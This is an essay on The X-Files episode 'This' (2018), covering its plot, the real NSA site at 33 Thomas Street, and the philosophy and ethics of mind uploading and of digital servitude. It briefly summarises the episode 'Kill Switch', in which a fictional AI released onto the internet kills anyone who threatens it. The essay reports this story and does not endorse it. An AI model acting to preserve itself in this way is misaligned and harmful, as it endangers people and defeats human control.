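# The X-Files episode "This" (2018) and its uploaded mind in a digital afterlife

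## What happens in the episode and how it was made

"This" is the second episode of the eleventh season of *The X-Files*, an American science fiction series about two FBI agents. Glen Morgan wrote and directed it, and Fox first aired it on 10 January 2018. The episode is about mind uploading, which means copying a person's mind into a computer so that the copy thinks and remembers as the person did. In the story, a secret group has copied the minds of a number of gifted people. After the originals die, the copies (the uploads) wake in a simulated world that looks like heaven. One of them asks the agents to destroy the simulation.

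The series, created by Chris Carter, first ran from 1993 to 2002. Fox Mulder (David Duchovny) believes in aliens and the paranormal; Dana Scully (Gillian Anderson) is a doctor who began as the sceptic. They work on the "X-files", cases the FBI cannot explain. Most episodes tell a self-contained story, often with a monster. The rest continue a long plot, which fans call the mythology, about officials who hide the existence of aliens. The show returned to television in 2016 with six episodes (Fortune, 2015), and a final season of ten followed in 2018.

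Mulder's allies in the original run included the Lone Gunmen, three hackers named Richard Langly, Melvin Frohike and John Byers who published a conspiracy newsletter. Morgan created them with his writing partner James Wong in the first season. They became popular enough to get their own series in 2001, which Fox cancelled after 13 episodes, and in 2002 the writers killed off all three with a weaponised virus. Langly has been dead for more than fifteen years when his face appears on Mulder's phone.

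### The plot

Mulder and Scully are asleep on the couch at Mulder's house in rural Virginia when Langly calls. He asks, "Am I dead?" and adds that if he is, "they know that I know." Almost at once, three gunmen break in. The agents kill two of them, and the third, a man with long pale hair, gets away. A second group, led by a young Russian commander, then arrives in two Humvees. Scully phones their boss, Assistant Director Walter Skinner, who tells them to surrender. The soldiers overpower and handcuff the agents and take Mulder's phone, but a kill switch on it stops them from finding out how Langly got through. Mulder and Scully escape into the woods, still handcuffed.

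Skinner finds them there and explains that the soldiers pursuing them work for Purlieu Services, an American security contractor headquartered in Moscow. A classified directive from the executive branch gives Purlieu precedence over the FBI. The agents do not trust Skinner enough to get into his car, but he has pointedly told Scully that the Gunmen are "buried in Arlington", so they go to the national cemetery.

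They find a far-fetched treasure hunt there. Langly's headstone faces the wrong way and carries the wrong birth date. According to Chris B's *THE X-FILES “This” Review*, the dates on the Gunmen's stones match the deaths of presidents, Scully knows each president's number, and the number left over directs the agents to another grave. It belongs to Deep Throat, one of Mulder's informants, who died in 1994. Behind the cross on his stone is a medallion with a QR code, which leads to a video about the Long Lines Building, a windowless tower in New York. The pale-haired man attacks them at the grave, and Mulder knocks him out.

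Mulder opened a file on that tower decades ago, but he can hardly walk into the office to fetch it. He and Scully surprise Skinner in a parking garage, where both sides draw guns before anyone starts talking. Skinner then shows them that the X-files are no longer tied to their office at all. After the unit closed in 2002, a private company digitised the files so that every intelligence agency could search them, and the company was Purlieu. The people hunting the agents have had access to all their work. Somebody has deleted the records on Langly and on the tower. In Frohike's folder, though, the agents find a file named after a song by the Ramones, Langly's favourite band, and it leads them to Karah Hamby, a professor of mathematics in Bethesda. (Some summaries of the episode call her Karen.)

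Hamby explains that she and Langly agreed years ago to let a company upload them so they could spend eternity together. She is writing out the algorithms for reaching Langly when the pale-haired man shoots her dead, and Scully kills him. In a bar, the agents use Hamby's phone and what she managed to write to reach Langly again. He describes a paradise made to his taste, tells them it is really a work camp, and begs them to destroy it.

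They take a bus to New York and bluff their way in, with Scully presenting Mulder as a dangerous prisoner wanted for questioning. The Russian commander catches them on the stairs. Scully fights her way out, and Mulder ends up in front of Erika Price (Barbara Hershey), who runs the simulation. Price belongs to a splinter group of the series' old conspiracy. Her group expects life on Earth to end soon and plans to escape into space. She tells Mulder that the simulation is a necessary step in evolution and that he won't want to destroy it once he understands it. Mulder plays along, asking whether killing his father, the longtime villain known as the Cigarette Smoking Man, would earn him a place, and whether Scully could come too. That gets him to the server room, where he fights the commander while Scully breaks through the glass and shuts the machines down.

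When the two return with more FBI agents, they find the floor empty and the servers gone. They go home and collapse on the couch. Then the phone lights up again, and Langly tells Mulder to destroy the backup, a stored copy from which the uploads can be restarted. Before Langly can say where it is, the dead assassin's face replaces his on the screen.

### What Morgan drew on

Morgan wanted to put Mulder and Scully on the run, as in Alfred Hitchcock's *North by Northwest* (1959), in which spies mistakenly pursue an innocent man played by Cary Grant. Purlieu, however, knows whom it is after and has files that confirm it. In Den of Geek's *The X-Files*, a short interview about the finished episode, Morgan also names *Black Mirror*, the British anthology series about people and their technology, as an inspiration.

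When the interviewer asked about copying and uploading a consciousness, Morgan said he had followed "the theory of computer simulation" for some time and that it would take a season of television to do the discussion justice. That is a slightly different subject. Simulation theory usually means the idea that our world might itself be a computation, which could be true even if nobody ever managed to copy a brain. Morgan had 43 minutes and spent a good part of them on gunfights and banter, so the episode mostly leaves the larger idea out. Some viewers looked for it anyway. In *“The X-Files,” Season 11, Episode 2 Recap*, the critic Uhlich noticed a misspelt middle name on Byers's headstone and half wondered whether such slips were deliberate hints that the whole season takes place in an alternate reality.

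Morgan took the premise fairly lightly. When Den of Geek asked whether Byers and Frohike had also reached the simulation, he replied that only Langly got in, as a reward for having seen the Ramones. Dean Haglund, who plays Langly, was a little more serious in a preview clip that TVLine (2018) reported on. Asked whether his character is alive, he answered, "That's the whole question of the episode, isn't it?"

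Morgan expected the episode to be half mythology and half stand-alone story. After he and Carter pitched their scripts to each other, Carter wrote Price into the season premiere, which aired a week before "This". Her appearance there tied the episode more closely to the conspiracy plot than Morgan had first planned.

Eat the Corn's *11X02* (2018), a long commentary on a fan site, states that Price's name comes from Erik Prince, the founder of the private security firm Blackwater. This is plausible, and the reviewer in Player.One's *New X-Files Episode ‘This’ Simulates A Plausible New World Order* calls her "Prince" almost throughout, apparently by accident. But Eat the Corn gives no source, and Morgan does not mention the link to Den of Geek, so it is best taken as a good guess. Purlieu also resembles Blackwater more than Price resembles Prince. WhatCulture's *The X-Files Season 11* compares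 Purlieu to Blackwater, which became notorious for killing civilians in Iraq and later changed its name, with the difference that Purlieu is willing to murder FBI agents. Price herself lectures on evolution and plans to leave the planet.

In January 2018 Robert Mueller, a former director of the FBI, was investigating Russian interference in the 2016 presidential election, and President Trump was openly at odds with the Bureau. This is the background to the Russians in the episode, the White House's backing of a contractor in Moscow, and Skinner's complaint that the FBI is "not in good standing with the White House these days". Morgan also changed the slogan in the opening titles from the usual "The Truth Is Out There" to "Accuse Your Enemies of That Which You Are Guilty". Eat the Corn found the change gratuitous, and it has little to do with uploaded minds.

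### The real Titanpointe

The tower in the episode is a real building at 33 Thomas Street in lower Manhattan, 550 feet tall, built of concrete and granite, with no windows. Uhlich points out that the episode wrongly gives the address as 33 Church Street. According to The Intercept's *The NSA’s Spy Hub in New York, Hidden in Plain Sight* (2016), the architect John Carl Warnecke designed it to protect long-distance telephone equipment and its operators from an atomic attack. Construction finished in 1974, and AT&T still uses the building. Warnecke's plans describe "a skyscraper to be inhabited by machines".

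Titanpointe is a real code name of the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications. According to the dialogue, documents from the whistleblower Edward Snowden indicated that the building had this name, which slightly overstates the evidence. The documents never explicitly name 33 Thomas Street as a surveillance site. The Intercept's reporters matched the name to the building by comparing the documents with architectural plans, public records and interviews with former AT&T employees.

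Their case is circumstantial but strong. An NSA travel guide from 2011 places Titanpointe in New York City and directs visiting staff to the FBI's field office, about a block from 33 Thomas Street. According to a second guide, from 2013, a partner code-named LITHIUM supervises the visits, and LITHIUM is the NSA's name for AT&T. The documents place a particular model of telephone switch at Titanpointe, and a former AT&T engineer remembered at least three of them inside 33 Thomas Street. The documents also describe a programme at Titanpointe for intercepting satellite traffic. 33 Thomas Street has satellite dishes on its roof and is the only address in the city where AT&T holds a licence for satellite earth stations.

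AT&T disputed part of this. A spokesman told The Intercept that NSA representatives have no access to any secure room in the part of the building the company owns. When the reporters pressed further, the company referred them to a 1983 deed under which a predecessor of Verizon kept some of the floors. The NSA declined to comment.

BLARNEY, the other code name in the episode, is also real. It is a surveillance programme that dates from the early 1970s and collects foreign communications with the help of commercial partners. NSA documents from 2012 and 2013 list Titanpointe as one of its three core sites. By July 2010 the agency had at least 40 court orders for spying under the programme, and the approved targets included the United Nations, the World Bank and at least 38 countries. The break-in also has some basis in fact, since Mulder and Scully enter the tower through the FBI field office,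 where NSA employees were supposed to report, according to the 2011 guide.

Morgan invented Purlieu, Price's boardroom and the servers holding the uploaded minds of dead geniuses. The Intercept describes equipment for tapping phone calls, faxes and internet traffic in transit, with the results passed to the NSA.

### Reception

The episode drew 3.95 million viewers in the United States on the night, 23 per cent fewer than the 5.15 million who watched the premiere a week before. Recordings and other late viewing raised the total to 5.94 million within seven days. Even so, no later episode that season drew a larger audience on the night, and the next one drew the same 3.95 million. Rotten Tomatoes, a website that sorts reviews into positive and negative, lists 17 of 18 reviews as positive, or 94 per cent, with an average rating of 7.7 out of 10.

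Most of the praise went to the two leads. Gizmodo Australia thought the episode succeeded mainly through its portrayal of Mulder and Scully's relationship, and *The X-Files recap* found the pair more alive than they had been in a long time. Eat the Corn, writing as a fan, found the plot secondary to the pleasure of watching two people in their fifties who know each other completely. Critics were also relieved after a premiere they had disliked. Nerdist called "This" the first episode since the show's return to embrace what is frightening about the present. Reviewers praised the pace too. Everything Is Scary's *The World is Different, Mulder* called the opening shoot-out "brilliantly edited", and Den of Geek's *The X-Files Season 11 Episode 2 Review*, which gave the episode four out of five, enjoyed action scenes that seemed to come out of 1997.

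Reviewers were more critical of the technology. Gizmodo Australia found the workings of the simulation vague but suitably spooky. Eat the Corn thought the script needed a rewrite and some technical advice, especially on the idea that phone calls could supply enough material to rebuild a mind. Uhlich criticized the climax, in which the agents enter a top-secret site with barely any effort, meet hardly any guards inside, and destroy the server fairly easily.

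## How Langly was copied, and whether the copy is Langly

### Two ways to copy a mind

The episode contains two accounts of how a person gets into the simulation, and they have very little in common.

Karah Hamby gives the first. As Chris B retells it, a company came to her and Langly with "the science and the math to prove that we could live forever". They signed a contract while both were alive. The company scanned the "salient features" of their brains and stored the result, and each upload was to start running when its original died. (Hamby dates the company's visit to fifteen years ago, by which time Langly had been dead for about a year. She is presumably rounding.)

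The second comes from Erika Price, who tells Mulder that her group can now upload a mind through any smartphone, taking a piece of it with every call. A preview of the season, *In season 11, The X-Files is slowly moving closer to Black Mirror*, called this ridiculous and pointless, since Price's group already persuades people to sign up by promising them eternity with their loved ones. Langly died in 2002, five years before the first iPhone, so his own upload must have come from a scan.

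Price talks as if phones transmitted parts of the mind itself. They can't, but they can collect what people say and how they behave, so the charitable reading is that her group infers a mind from its behaviour. Hamby's company copies the brain that produces the behaviour, so its method would go wrong in different ways.

The scan has to capture the brain's "salient" features, but nobody knows which features those are. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) call this a central unresolved question in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, a survey of the research. An electron microscope can show which neurons connect to which, but it captures very little of the chemistry that determines how strong a connection is or how easily a neuron fires. Hormones and the brain's non-neuronal cells may matter too. An upload built from the wiring alone could have all of Langly's connections and still react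 in ways he never would.

The second method resembles an example from Zanichelli and colleagues, a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model can write convincingly in the diarist's style and repeat the diarist's opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely make something up. They contrast this with an emulation, which reproduces the workings of the brain itself and would find the memory or report that it was missing. The diary holds far less information than the brain of the person who wrote it. A Langly built from phone calls would have the same problem. He might be excellent on the Ramones but hopeless on anything the original Langly never mentioned over the phone, which presumably includes the important things, since Langly was a paranoid hacker.

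The philosopher David Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, an excerpt from a longer 2010 paper, is more open than Eat the Corn was to rebuilding a mind from records, which he calls reconstructive uploading. The records might include brain scans, genetic material, video, the person's writings and other people's memories. Human brains can only be built in so many ways, so even limited records might rule out many possibilities. But Chalmers imagines a superintelligent AI doing the reconstruction, and he gives it extensive video and detailed brain images to get something close to a working duplicate, while Price has only phone calls. Eat the Corn seems right about her version, even if one with richer records could work.

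### What the upload remembers

Suppose the company scans Langly in June 1999 and stores the scan. He goes back to his newsletter, learns new things, and changes his mind about a few others. After he dies of the virus in 2002, somebody starts the upload.

The copy remembers Langly's life up to the 1999 scan, but not his last three years or the virus that killed him. It has no sense of having waited, because a stored file has no experiences. To the copy, arriving in paradise seems to follow immediately after the scan.

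This is why he has to ask Mulder whether he is dead. He can't remember dying, because the original Langly died three years after the scan. If he knew that he was an upload and that uploads start only at death, he could infer that the original was dead. But it is hard for him to tell that he is an upload, because the simulation passes for ordinary life. According to WhatCulture, one clue is that the sun has no warmth. Even then, his inference would depend on the company having followed its own rule, while someone outside the simulation could check directly.

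Langly's memory of the years before the scan also has gaps. Chris B describes Mulder coming back to him in something like dreams, as a repressed memory resurfacing. The scan may have missed some things, or the company may have hidden them, but the episode leaves this open.

A company could shrink the gap between the copy and the original by updating the copy while the original was still alive. Researchers call a model of one particular brain a "digital twin". IFLScience's *How Close Are Scientists To Creating "Digital Twins" Of Human Brains?* (2026) describes it as a model that would "retain the ability to learn, adapt, and respond like the original". Price's method has an advantage that nobody in the episode mentions. If every call adds a piece, the copy is current up to the last call, though it may lack detail. Hamby's scan captures much more detail but starts to go out of date as soon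 as it is made.

### Why wait until death?

Reviewers could not see why an upload should start only when its original dies. Eat the Corn found no reason for it, and the *Black Mirror* preview complained that the episode never explains the claim. WhatCulture pointed out that the upload would be no less alive if the original Langly were in a coma.

The most convincing explanation, from the reviewer at Bureau42, is that the writers needed the rule to prove that Langly really is dead and to blame the conspiracy for the deaths of real people such as Steve Jobs and Michael Crichton. The proof mattered to fans because an official comic-book series had revealed that the Lone Gunmen faked their deaths. When a reader asked whether a digital Langly could have existed alongside a living one, the reviewer saw no reason why not.

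One commenter on Eat the Corn defended the rule by suggesting that the system allows only one running instance of each person, to avoid conflicts. That would be a reason not to run two Langlys on the same server, but it doesn't explain why the living Langly, who isn't on the server, should count as an instance. Secrecy might be a better motive, because a living Langly who found out what his upload was doing would have published it in the Lone Gunmen's newspaper.

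The rule also hides a problem. Suppose a technician breaks it in 2001 and starts the upload while Langly is at his desk. Both remember the same childhood and the same scan, and both think of themselves as Langly. If Frohike spills hot coffee on the one at the desk, the one in the computer feels nothing. Nobody would say that Langly had moved into the computer, because he is still at his desk. When he later dies, nothing passes from him to the upload, and nothing inside the computer changes. If the upload was not Langly the day before, it is hard to see how a death somewhere else could turn it into him.

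This never comes up when the company keeps to the rule, because there is only ever one Langly to ask, and it is easy to think of him as having travelled.

### Parfit's answer

Derek Parfit noticed the same thing about teleportation in *Why Our Identity Is Not What Matters*, a set of extracts from his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. In his story, a machine on Earth records the state of every cell in his body and destroys the body. Another machine on Mars then builds an exact replica out of new matter. Many people are happy to treat this as a fast way to travel, because the original is gone before the replica exists. In the next version, which Parfit calls the Branch-Line Case, a new scanner leaves him alive but damages his heart, so he will die within days. He talks to his replica on a screen. The replica promises to look after his wife and finish his book, but this doesn't comfort him much.

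Most people think the man on Earth is about to die and the man on Mars is somebody else. Parfit accepts that they are two people, but he denies that this makes the prospect nearly as bad as ordinary death.

His argument uses another imaginary case. People have survived with only half a brain, so you would survive if surgeons moved half of yours into another body and destroyed the rest. Now suppose that they transplant both halves, into two different bodies, and that each half has the full range of abilities. Two people wake up, each with your memories and character. You can't be both, since they are two different people who could live on opposite sides of the world, and there is no reason to think you are one rather than the other. But it would be odd to call the operation fatal. He asks, "How could a double success be a failure?", since each transplant alone would have saved you.

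Parfit concludes that there is no hidden fact about which person, if either, is you. He compares the case to the French Socialist Party, which split in 1881. Someone who knows all the details of the split already knows what happened, even if they can still ask whether the old party ceased to exist or carried on as one of the new ones. He thinks the best description of the brain case is that neither person is you, but that this doesn't matter much. Psychological continuity is what matters, meaning the overlapping chains of memory, intention and character that tie a person to their own past and future, and you have that with both people.

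On this view, Langly had good reason in 1999 to regard the upload as about as good as survival, provided the scan worked. Whether to call the upload "Langly" is mostly a choice about how to use the name.

The delay complicates this, however, because the original Langly lived on for years after the scan, while in Parfit's story the two lives overlap for a few days. The upload continues the man who was scanned, without anything he thought or did afterwards, so the man who died in 2002 gained less from it than the man who signed the contract. The start-at-death rule doesn't change this. It only stops the two continuations of the 1999 Langly, one in the flesh and one in the computer, from running at the same time.

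The philosopher Bernard Williams would object to giving the rule any weight. He held that whether some future person is you must depend only on how that person is related to you, not on what happens to anyone else. Parfit illustrates the point with a second replica on Io, a moon of Jupiter. If identity requires that there be only one replica, the replica on Mars stops being you when the one on Io wakes up, even though he notices nothing. It would be just as strange for an upload to become Langly because a man died in another building.

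### Chalmers on uploads

Chalmers separates two questions about uploading, whether an upload would be conscious and whether it would be the same person. He applies Parfit's arguments to uploading, which Parfit himself did not write about. In Chalmers's terms, Langly's case is both nondestructive (the original brain survives the scan) and delayed.

On consciousness, Chalmers asks us to imagine replacing a brain one neuron at a time with circuits that do exactly the same job, so that the person behaves normally throughout. Either consciousness disappears suddenly when a single neuron is replaced, or it fades while the person keeps insisting that nothing has changed, or it stays. He finds the last by far the most plausible and concludes that a good enough upload would be conscious. Philosophers who think consciousness is essentially biological reject this, and if they are right, no one uploaded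 to Langly's digital afterlife is conscious.

An upload that is conscious in the same way as the original is not necessarily the same person. A perfect twin of Chalmers would have experiences just like his, but the twin's survival would not save Chalmers if he were killed. Chalmers gives two arguments about whether an upload is the original person, with opposite conclusions. In the first, a man called Dave survives a brain scan, leaving the original, BioDave, and the upload, DigiDave. It is natural to say that BioDave is Dave. But if DigiDave is not Dave in this case, it is hard to see why he would be Dave if the scan had destroyed the brain.

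In the second argument, digital parts replace one per cent of Dave's brain each month for a hundred months. No single replacement seems to kill him, so the fully digital Dave at the end should still be Dave. If the process takes hours, or even seconds, it begins to look like an ordinary upload. Chalmers's instinct is that a person would survive uploading, but he would hesitate to let anyone destroy his brain to do it.

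Closest-continuer theories hold that a person survives as whatever later being is most closely related to them. While Langly is alive, that being is Langly. Once he is dead, it could be the upload. This would suit Hamby's company very well, because it fits the start-at-death rule. But the theory faces Williams's objection, and Chalmers also notes that some people will find it unacceptable for survival to depend on outside facts.

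Chalmers thinks the same options apply to a person rebuilt from records. If a future AI reconstructed Einstein, an optimist would say that Einstein had woken from a long coma, and a pessimist would say that at best a copy of him had survived. The same options would apply to Price's phone uploads, if they could ever be accurate enough to raise the question.

Philosophers have not settled any of this. In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, cited by Chalmers, 38 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that a teleported person survives, and 31 per cent the view that the person dies.

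When Langly talks to the agents, he says, "You're real and I'm not, is that right?" Sage, in *The X-Files Season 11, Episode 2 “This”*, takes this to mean that he knows he is no longer really himself. But he could be real without being Langly. If Chalmers is right about consciousness and the scan was good enough, the upload is conscious and as real as Mulder. The reviewer at The Young Folks decided that "Langly's still Langly" and added that the deaths of the Gunmen still hurt. Both can be true, because Mulder has got back his friend as he was when scanned, but the Langly who lived on after the scan is still dead and buried in Arlington.

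### "Kill Switch"

*The X-Files* had an earlier story about uploading, "Kill Switch" (1998), by the science fiction writers William Gibson and Tom Maddox. Player.One treats "This" as a sequel to it. In "Kill Switch", a programmer has released an artificial intelligence onto the internet, where it kills anyone who threatens it. Two of his colleagues, Esther Nairn and David Markham, are in love and want to upload themselves into the AI. According to the fan transcript at The X Files Transcripts Archive, Esther hopes they can leave their "inefficient bodies" and live together forever, which is more or less what Hamby wanted with Langly.

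The agents find David dead in a harness inside the AI's trailer. Esther straps herself into another harness, starts the upload, and dies as a beam from an orbiting weapon destroys the trailer. Scully thinks Esther is gone and says that "electrons chasing each other through a circuit" are not life. Mulder asks what people are besides electrical and chemical impulses. Langly is one of three men who then see a rude message in Esther's style appear on Frohike's screen.

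Esther's upload does not rely on a stored scan, so if it worked, she would remember everything up to the last moment and, unlike Langly, would probably not need to ask whether she was dead. No living Esther would remain to compete with it. But she wants to be "mingled so completely" with David that the two become one, which raises the question of whether either person would be left after the merger, rather than Langly's problem of how one person could become two.

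Goody and Mackay (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, surveillance and the (post-)human in The X-Files*, discuss "Kill Switch" at some length and suggest that the AI may have merged with Esther's uploaded mind. They also cover "Ghost in the Machine" from the first season and "Rm9sbG9eZX.Jz", which aired a few weeks after "This", but they do not discuss "This". They focus on machines that come to life and watch people, whereas Langly is a person who ended up in a machine. Still, Price's phones seem relevant to a chapter about surveillance.

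### Brain emulation in 2025 and 2026

The closest anyone has come to Hamby's method is a model of a fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and about fifty million connections. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems showed it driving a simulated body that walks and grooms itself. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) says the model cannot form memories because it has no rules for changing its own connections. A human brain has 86 billion neurons, and Hi-News.ru's *Цифровая копия человеческого мозга* (2026) adds that researchers still cannot observe a living one in enough detail or keep a model up to date with it. Even a mouse brain is out of reach for now. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate that mapping one would cost $200–300 million for the images and another $7–21 billion for people to check the traced neurons. These maps also require a dead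 brain cut into very thin slices, so nobody could be copied this way and go on living, as Langly did. Researchers would also need a way to read memories out of such a map, and the research group Carboncopies is helping to build up a $100,000 prize for the first real demonstration. Imitation from personal data is much further along. A language model can already pick up a person's style and opinions from what they wrote, but not the memories they never wrote down.

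## A simulated heaven that is a work camp

When Langly reaches the agents in the bar, he first describes the pleasures of the simulation. "It's like I designed heaven," he says. He eats hot dogs and doughnuts all day, and no one dies of cancer or Alzheimer's. The Ramones play "California Sun" every night. The New England Patriots, then the dominant team in American football, never win. There is apparently a lot of sex too, and Uhlich notes that neither the sex nor the gluttony has any consequences.

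Langly then tells them that the place is a work camp and the people in it are "digital slaves" whose minds an elite uses to develop science. Reviewers heard his next words differently. Chris B reports that the elite will use the science to "leave your world", while Player.One reports "rule your world". "Leave" fits Price's plans better. Even the sun in the simulation has no warmth, and Langly complains that the place has no choice or diversity and that the uploads are "not allowed to have dreams, goals, nothing for ourselves".

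*The X-Files recap* compares the speech to *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's 1932 novel about a society that keeps its members docile with drugs and entertainment. Langly's heaven works in much the same way, but he has seen through it.

### The captives and their work

Langly says that Steve Jobs, Michael Crichton and Marvin Minsky are in the simulation with him. X-Files Body Count's *Season 11 Episode 2 This* (2018), a blog post that tallies the episode's dead, lists all three, though it calls Minsky "Martin". Jobs, who died in 2011, co-founded Apple. Minsky, who died in 2016, co-founded the artificial intelligence laboratory at MIT. Crichton, who died in 2008, wrote *Jurassic Park*, and Frame Rated wondered why anyone would upload him. He had a medical degree, and he also wrote and directed *Westworld* (1973), in which the robots that serve the guests at a theme park start killing them.

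Price's group wants the captives' research for colonising space. *In season 11, The X-Files is slowly moving closer to Black Mirror* explains that in the season premiere the group has already begun building Dyson spheres, vast structures around a star that capture its energy, and that the captives are the real source of its technological leaps. Eat the Corn points out that uploads would make better colonists than living people, because they need no oxygen or food and produce no waste. Price may see the captives as a prototype for such colonists as well as a workforce, since she tells Mulder that when her group leaves the planet, "this life will have evolved into that."

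According to X-Files Body Count, Langly is the only one who has worked out that he is in a simulation. The *Black Mirror* preview raises the question of how he managed it when Jobs didn't, which the episode doesn't really answer.

It is also unclear how people can do useful research on space travel without noticing that they are working for someone. Uhlich's description may help explain this, since he says that whatever the captives imagine inside the simulation can become real outside it, for the benefit of a few. Perhaps nobody gives them orders at all. Minsky spent his life thinking about hard problems because he liked to, and he would probably carry on if someone gave him a blackboard and unlimited time. Price's staff would only have to copy down what he wrote. On this reading, the doughnuts help the research, because healthy, contented people with no chores can think all day.

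The preview compares the captives to the inmates of the Attic in *Dollhouse*, a 2009 television series in which a company uses human brains as computers. The Attic keeps its inmates in nightmares. Price's simulated heaven seems better for the owner, since people in a nightmare try to get out.

### What is wrong with it

Langly makes several complaints in his speech without separating them. Price's group has deceived the captives about where they are and whom they work for. The captives cannot refuse the work or leave, and they have no goals of their own. Imagining an afterlife with only some of these faults shows how much each one matters.

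If Price's staff greeted every new upload, showed them the plans for the spacecraft and told them that nobody gets to leave, the uploads would still be slaves. Most slaves in history knew that they were slaves, and it didn't free them. Digital servitude means work taken from an upload that cannot refuse, leave or keep what it produces, whether or not it knows the facts. But knowledge would give the uploads some bargaining power. Minsky could stop working, or hand in designs with a subtle flaw in the airlock. Price would then have to threaten him or alter his mind, which is presumably why she prefers him not to know.

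In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively propose that nobody should use an AI for work without its informed consent if it can give consent. They don't think consent is always enough. Someone might engineer a mind to agree, or an unusually compliant individual might copy itself into an enormous exploited underclass because employers want such workers. An upload who agreed to the work while alive but can no longer back out would also be in a poor position.

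A contented captive who never learns the truth is a harder case. Nobody forces Minsky to do anything, he enjoys every day, and he would laugh if someone asked him whether he was a slave.

The philosopher Robert Nozick discussed a similar life in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined an experience machine that could make you feel you were writing a great novel or making a friend while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. Nozick thought you would not plug in for life, for three reasons. We want to do things, not just have the experience of doing them. We also want to be a certain sort of person, and somebody floating in a tank isn't any sort of person. Finally, the machine would confine us to a world no deeper than what people can construct.

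If Nozick is right, the captives can lose something important without ever feeling the loss. But his case differs from theirs in two ways. His volunteers know what they are choosing and come out every two years to pick their next experiences, while Minsky had no such choice. The second difference favours Price, because Minsky's research is real, whereas a person in Nozick's tank only seems to write a novel. If Minsky's calculations are right, the spacecraft will fly, although he is wrong about whom he is doing the work for.

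Nozick's intuition is also weaker when people imagine that they are already inside a simulation. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard (2010) asked students to suppose that their lives so far had been simulated and that they could now leave. When he told them nothing about their real lives, nearly half wanted to stay. Some of Langly's fellow captives might well want to stay too.

That would be a good reason to ask them before shutting anything down, but it wouldn't make them free. A slave with a kind owner is still a slave, because the owner can stop being kind at any time. Price can switch Minsky off when he runs out of ideas, and he can't stop her. An exit wouldn't help him either, because the lie keeps him from knowing there is anywhere to go. So the contented captives are slaves too, although Langly is worse off because he knows he is a captive.

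### Willing servants

If the uploads knew everything about their situation and could leave whenever they liked, but someone had made them want only to design spacecraft, they would all stay.

The philosopher Steve Petersen defended something close to this in "The Ethics of Robot Servitude" (2007). He argued that it could be permissible to build robots who are persons in the moral sense and love doing our laundry. Humans don't choose their basic desires either, which come from genes and upbringing. A robot who longs to do laundry, and gets to do it, is living well by its own standards.

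Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza objected to this kind of design in "Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom" (2020). They imagine a conscious probe designed to want to fly into the Sun, where it will send back data and die. Although the probe goes happily, they think its makers have wronged it by building someone who places too little value on their own life. In their view, an AI with the moral standing of a human should be able to recognise its own worth, and should be free to explore its values and perhaps reject the ones its designers gave it.

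This seems right about the probe, but it is less obvious that a robot with a passion for laundry lacks self-respect, since plenty of people devote themselves to stranger things. Even if Petersen is right, his argument doesn't help Price much. He is defending the creation of new beings, and Langly already had goals when he arrived, such as exposing people like Price. To make him a willing servant, she would have to remove those goals, which is closer to brainwashing a man than to building a robot.

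Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, suggest testing such designs by asking what we would think if someone did the same to human children. Parents pass on their values all the time, but a plan to engineer particular inclinations into a child's genes would make many people uneasy, even if it were safe. The test rests on a principle of non-discrimination: if two beings function in the same way and have the same conscious experience, they have the same moral status, whatever they are made of. Minds very unlike ours might still need different treatment because their interests differ. They note that this reason does not apply to emulations of human brains, so Price cannot use it to justify how she treats the uploaded Langly. If the scan was good enough, she may not do anything to the upload that she may not do to a living Langly.

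*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* mostly deals with nearly the opposite of Langly's problem. Digital minds might be so cheap to run, and so good at turning resources into well-being, that their claims would crowd out those of humans. Shulman and Bostrom consider a compromise that gives such minds 99.99 per cent of all resources and humans the rest, which would still make humans very rich. In the episode, Price's group keeps everything. Shulman and Bostrom also suggest that people may owe compensation to early AI systems that greatly benefit others, and that keeping copies of those systems would make it possible to compensate them later. A backup of Langly could allow this, but Price keeps hers so that he can go on working.

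Petersen's argument matters more for present-day AI systems, which do not begin as a person with other plans, because training shapes their inclinations from the start. Bostrom and Shulman think it is not obvious whether current or near-term systems are conscious to any degree. If these systems have no experiences or interests, nobody can enslave them. The philosopher Adam Bales argues in "Against Willing Servitude" (2025) that if future AI systems have moral status, designing them to be willing servants would violate their autonomy. In August 2025 the AI company Anthropic gave some of its Claude models the ability to end persistently abusive conversations, partly as a precaution in case the models' welfare matters. This gives those models a limited form of the exit that Langly lacks, since they can leave a conversation but cannot quit their work.

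### A hundred Minskys

Price's business plan leaves out copying uploads and speeding them up. In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson tried to predict how an economy of uploads, which he calls ems, would work. He expects employers to copy the most productive people repeatedly, until most ems descend from a few hundred originals. Many copies would exist only to do a single task, and would then end or retire. Employers would also run ems much faster than human brains. Shulman and Bostrom cite Hanson's estimate that doubling an upload's speed would take roughly twice the hardware, up to speeds well beyond a human's.

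Suppose Price makes 100 copies of one researcher and runs each at ten times human speed. Each copy does ten years of work in a calendar year, so together they do 100 × 10 = 1,000 researcher-years. On Hanson's estimate, this needs about as much hardware as 1,000 uploads at ordinary speed, but the faster copies can finish in one year a problem that takes one person ten years of continuous thought.

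The real gain would be smaller, because a hundred copies of Minsky would have the same blind spots and several might have the same idea at the same time. They would also have to wait like anyone else for physical tests, such as those of a rocket engine.

Copying uploaded minds and running them faster would create an enormous workforce, but the villains never try it in the episode. They don't use their backup to put a second Langly to work. They don't speed anyone up either, although Price believes that life on Earth will end soon. Instead, they upload famous people one at a time, though they would hardly need Crichton if they could copy Minsky.

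Copying a mind or running it faster would also multiply the wrong. Bostrom and Shulman hold that running the same mind twice produces twice as much experience, and that time should be measured as the mind experiences it. At ten times human speed, the 100 copies would serve 1,000 years every calendar year. If Langly had been running at that speed since his death in 2002, he would have heard "California Sun" every night for more than 150 subjective years.

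The slavery also looks less necessary economically. Shulman and Bostrom expect that if people can keep producing digital minds, competition may push wages down towards the cost of running them. Employing free uploads would then cost little more than enslaving them, so slavery might save Price very little money, though it would help her keep her secrets.

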